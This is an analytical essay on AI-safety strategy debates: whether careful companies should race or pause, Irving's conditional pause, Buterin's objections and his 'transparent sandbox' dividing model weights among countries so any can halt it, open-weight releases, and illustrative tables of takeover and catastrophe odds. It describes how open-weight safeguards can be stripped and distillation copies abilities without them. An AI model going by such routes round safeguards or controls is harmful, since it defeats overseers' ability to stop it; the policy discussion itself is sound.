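In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) supports Alexander by arguing that a company with a lead and some market power can afford to be careful. It can pay to watch a model closely during training and to delay it when something looks wrong, both of which are expensive. If the leaders paused, he argues, others would catch up, and everyone would then have to take more risks to stay competitive. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says it didn't influence his views.

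Decker's argument shows that a company with a lead can afford to be cautious, but not that it will be. The company could instead spend its profits on extending its lead, and it would always have a reason to, since a bigger lead would make it safer to pause later.

### Replies from Mowshowitz and Irving

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A might fail and that the world needs to prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict much less than Alexander claims. In his view, the world as a whole should work on both, but not every person has to. He also expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. For example, a few well-publicized resignations could frighten a company's leaders into taking alignment more seriously, while most of its safety staff stayed.

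Irving defends the conditional pause, in which a company stops alone but resumes training if nobody follows. The company would choose whether to halt only its large training runs or also small experiments meant to make AI more capable. Managers could fit the pause to the teams they already have, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition across an industry. The company would then work with other companies and countries on a stricter version.

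Irving doesn't think a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than an actual pause, even though the promise requires nothing until others act. To keep it, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors were really stopping, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. His own plan, in which the company pauses first, has the same problem later, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. But the company would already be paused while it decided, rather than still racing as it would be under a conditional promise.

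The freedom to define the pause is also a weakness, because a company could halt its most visible work and look responsible while hardly slowing down. Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining would delay progress by only two or three days.

The strength of the case for stopping depends mostly on how much a careful company's lead would improve humanity's odds of survival. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, there is a 10% chance of a global pause if the careful company keeps racing, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if a pause happens. The last column shows how likely a pause would have to become for stopping to be the better choice.

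| What people believe | Survival without a global pause if the company races | Survival without a global pause if it stops | Chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful leader helps a lot | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Alignment is nearly hopeless in a race | 5% | 3% | 12% |
| The company would stop only briefly | 50% | 45% | 20% |

To support stopping, someone who thinks a careful leader helps a lot would need to believe that one company's decision could quadruple the chance of a global pause. That is hard to believe, because no major laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless should support stopping even if it barely raises that chance. Irving's plan would only need to double the chance, because the company could rejoin the race before it had lost much. So Alexander's objections are strong against the complete version of SURA, but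 a company that agreed with him about alignment might still have good reason to try a short pause.

The table leaves out the time lost by racing. If the careful company's presence at the frontier brings superintelligence forward by a year, and the company then pauses for three months, people still lose nine months. Alexander could reply that three months with the nearly finished system would be more useful than a year without it. That may be true for alignment research, but it is much less likely for installing defences, which is slower.

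### Buterin's objection to Plan C

Buterin begins his reply by comparing Alexander's plan with a post from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his side to dominate AI. He finds Alexander's tone far better, but thinks both men argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that the good guys, meaning their own side, should therefore build it before the bad guys do. In his summary, the pause in Plan C would start just before AI became truly dangerous, and the careful companies would release their AI at the last moment before the others caught up.

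Buterin's main objection to Plan C draws on a 2010s essay in which Alexander himself called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and Plan C fails this test because chips and clever engineers work just as well for a tyrant. If five companies each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and the race gives the most careful one no advantage.

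EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's prediction that companies in this position would come to see each other as threats, which would give each a reason to become more secretive and trust fewer people. A small group of executives and officials could end up making the decisions for everyone. Buterin traces this to a change in the AI community around San Francisco, which he thinks once looked for principles nearly anyone could accept and now mostly asks which small group should win.

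Alexander's plan differs from the nationalist one only at the end, when his companies are supposed to stop. Until then, a company following Plan C and a company that simply wants to win would do the same things, and each would say that the time to stop hadn't come yet. A careful company could distinguish itself by announcing in advance what would make it stop and letting outside evaluators check. Without that, its competitors and the public have little reason to believe it.

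The pause in Plan C might also be very short, since it can last only as long as the lead. Lee and Barry estimate that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. American companies have stronger unreleased models, which might add some months to the lead, but Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models too. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Unless the lead grows, Plan C would give researchers less time than either Amodei or Lifland thinks is needed.

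### Alexander's answer and Pace's

In the part of his answer that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should therefore surrender. Similarly, he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

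Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and a second country does the same to get there first and disarm it.

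Alexander's comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. A careful company's superintelligence might accidentally kill everyone on Earth, which neither Ukraine's army nor the Democrats could do. His nuclear example is the closest to AI, but a country can protect itself with weapons it never uses, whereas having the best AI doesn't deter a reckless competitor from building its own.

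Pace's comparisons have the opposite fault. The citizens' army would be wrong even if it were certain to win, mainly because nobody should overthrow a democracy. If a careful company could cut the chance of extinction from 40% to 10%, many people would want it to win despite the remaining risk. But Pace is right to ask what happens once the cartels are gone. A company that races only because of its worst competitor should be able to say what it would do if that competitor stopped.

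### What Buterin would do instead

EconoTimes reports that Buterin wants international oversight, widely distributed defensive AI, and cryptographic ways to check what developers are doing. For people who think their work at an AI company is too dangerous, he suggests resigning and explaining why in public, working on something purely beneficial, or leaving the field quietly.

His most original idea is a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights among countries. A large model processes text through a series of layers, so one way to divide the weights would be by layer. If Canada held the first third of the layers, Japan the second and Brazil the last, each would run its own part and pass the result on. Any of the three could stop the model, and none could run it secretly. Buterin's soft pause works on the same principle.

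However, whoever trains a model normally has all of its weights before anyone can divide them. The countries would also have to share the training and make sure nobody secretly copied the other parts. Even then, someone with enough access to the model's answers could use them to train an imitation.

Buterin also objects to the way AI companies talk about sharing their wealth. He says their plans mostly concern people in their own countries and give nobody else a legal right to anything. This is a fair criticism of a company that says it is building AI for humanity. A person in Kenya might benefit greatly from the cures for disease that Amodei describes, but she would depend on the generosity of people she can't vote for or sue.

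Few of these proposals deal with a company that races anyway. International oversight could stop one, but only if the governments concerned agreed to it, which would make it much like Alexander's Plan A. So both men would prefer an international agreement, but they disagree about what careful people should do until there is one.

### The argument over open-weight models

The most practical disagreement is whether companies should let anyone download their best models. In July 2026, most of the largest technology companies supported an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and government action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the programmer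 Xe Iaso (2026) calls this "what amounts to a ban".

Whether Iaso is right depends on the test. Suppose a model passes if users can't get it to help them make a biological weapon. A closed model might pass because a separate system blocks dangerous answers, while an equally capable open-weight model would fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. The test would then forbid only the open model, but that wouldn't make it unfair, because the open model would be more dangerous. If Anthropic wants such a test, it should admit that the test would ban open-weight models above some level of ability, and say what that level is.

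An American law would also do little about Chinese open-weight models, including the one that is best at hacking. If testing requirements discouraged American companies from releasing open-weight models, people could download Chinese ones instead. This is partly why Anthropic focuses so much on chips and distillation. It argues that China can't overtake America without American chips.

Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and can't take the phrase "distillation attackers" seriously. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, so they have little standing to complain about copying. Distillation is still a safety problem, because a competitor can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. It also shortens the lead that Plan C depends on.

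The strongest reason to keep the best models closed for a while is that nobody knows what they will be able to do. In early December, American security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new codes after advances in cryptography. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. A six-month lead gives defenders six months to react, as long as the leading company tells them what it found.

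Buterin's case for open weights is strongest if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, when countries without industry were at the mercy of those that had it. He doesn't want a few people in one country deciding who will be "second-class, first-class and business-class" citizens. The case is much weaker if superintelligence is about to arrive and defences aren't ready. Buterin takes both scenarios seriously, and the best policy for one may be terrible in the other.

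### How many people should hold powerful AI?

Spreading AI widely makes it harder for anyone to seize permanent power, but it also means more people could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each organization that holds the most powerful AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a lone holder also has a 20% chance of seizing permanent power, and that this chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of holders. The last column shows the results if better defences cut each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%.

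| Holders | Chance that someone seizes power | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of either | Chance of either with better defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 19% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how decentralization can either help or harm safety. Going from one holder to five makes the world safer, but going from five to twenty makes it more dangerous, unless people have built better defences first, in which case it makes the world slightly safer. This is a good argument for d/acc's emphasis on defence, and against releasing the weights of the most powerful models today, because a release creates thousands of holders at once.

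To justify such a release, Buterin would have to show that defences had made each extra holder far less dangerous than in this example. His best evidence comes from software, where large companies can already fix flaws quickly. The evidence in biology is much weaker, so a model that could help design a virus should stay closed for longer than one that could only help hackers.

Alexander and Amodei would have to show that a leading company couldn't keep power for itself. In the example, one company would be as safe as five only if outside checks cut its chance of seizing power from 20% to about 8%. The checks would have to work against whoever was in charge later, because well-meaning executives can change their minds or lose their jobs.

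The number of holders of an AI model is easier to increase than to reduce, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. That is a reason to start with a few holders and add more as defences improve, provided that someone outside the group can make them share the model.
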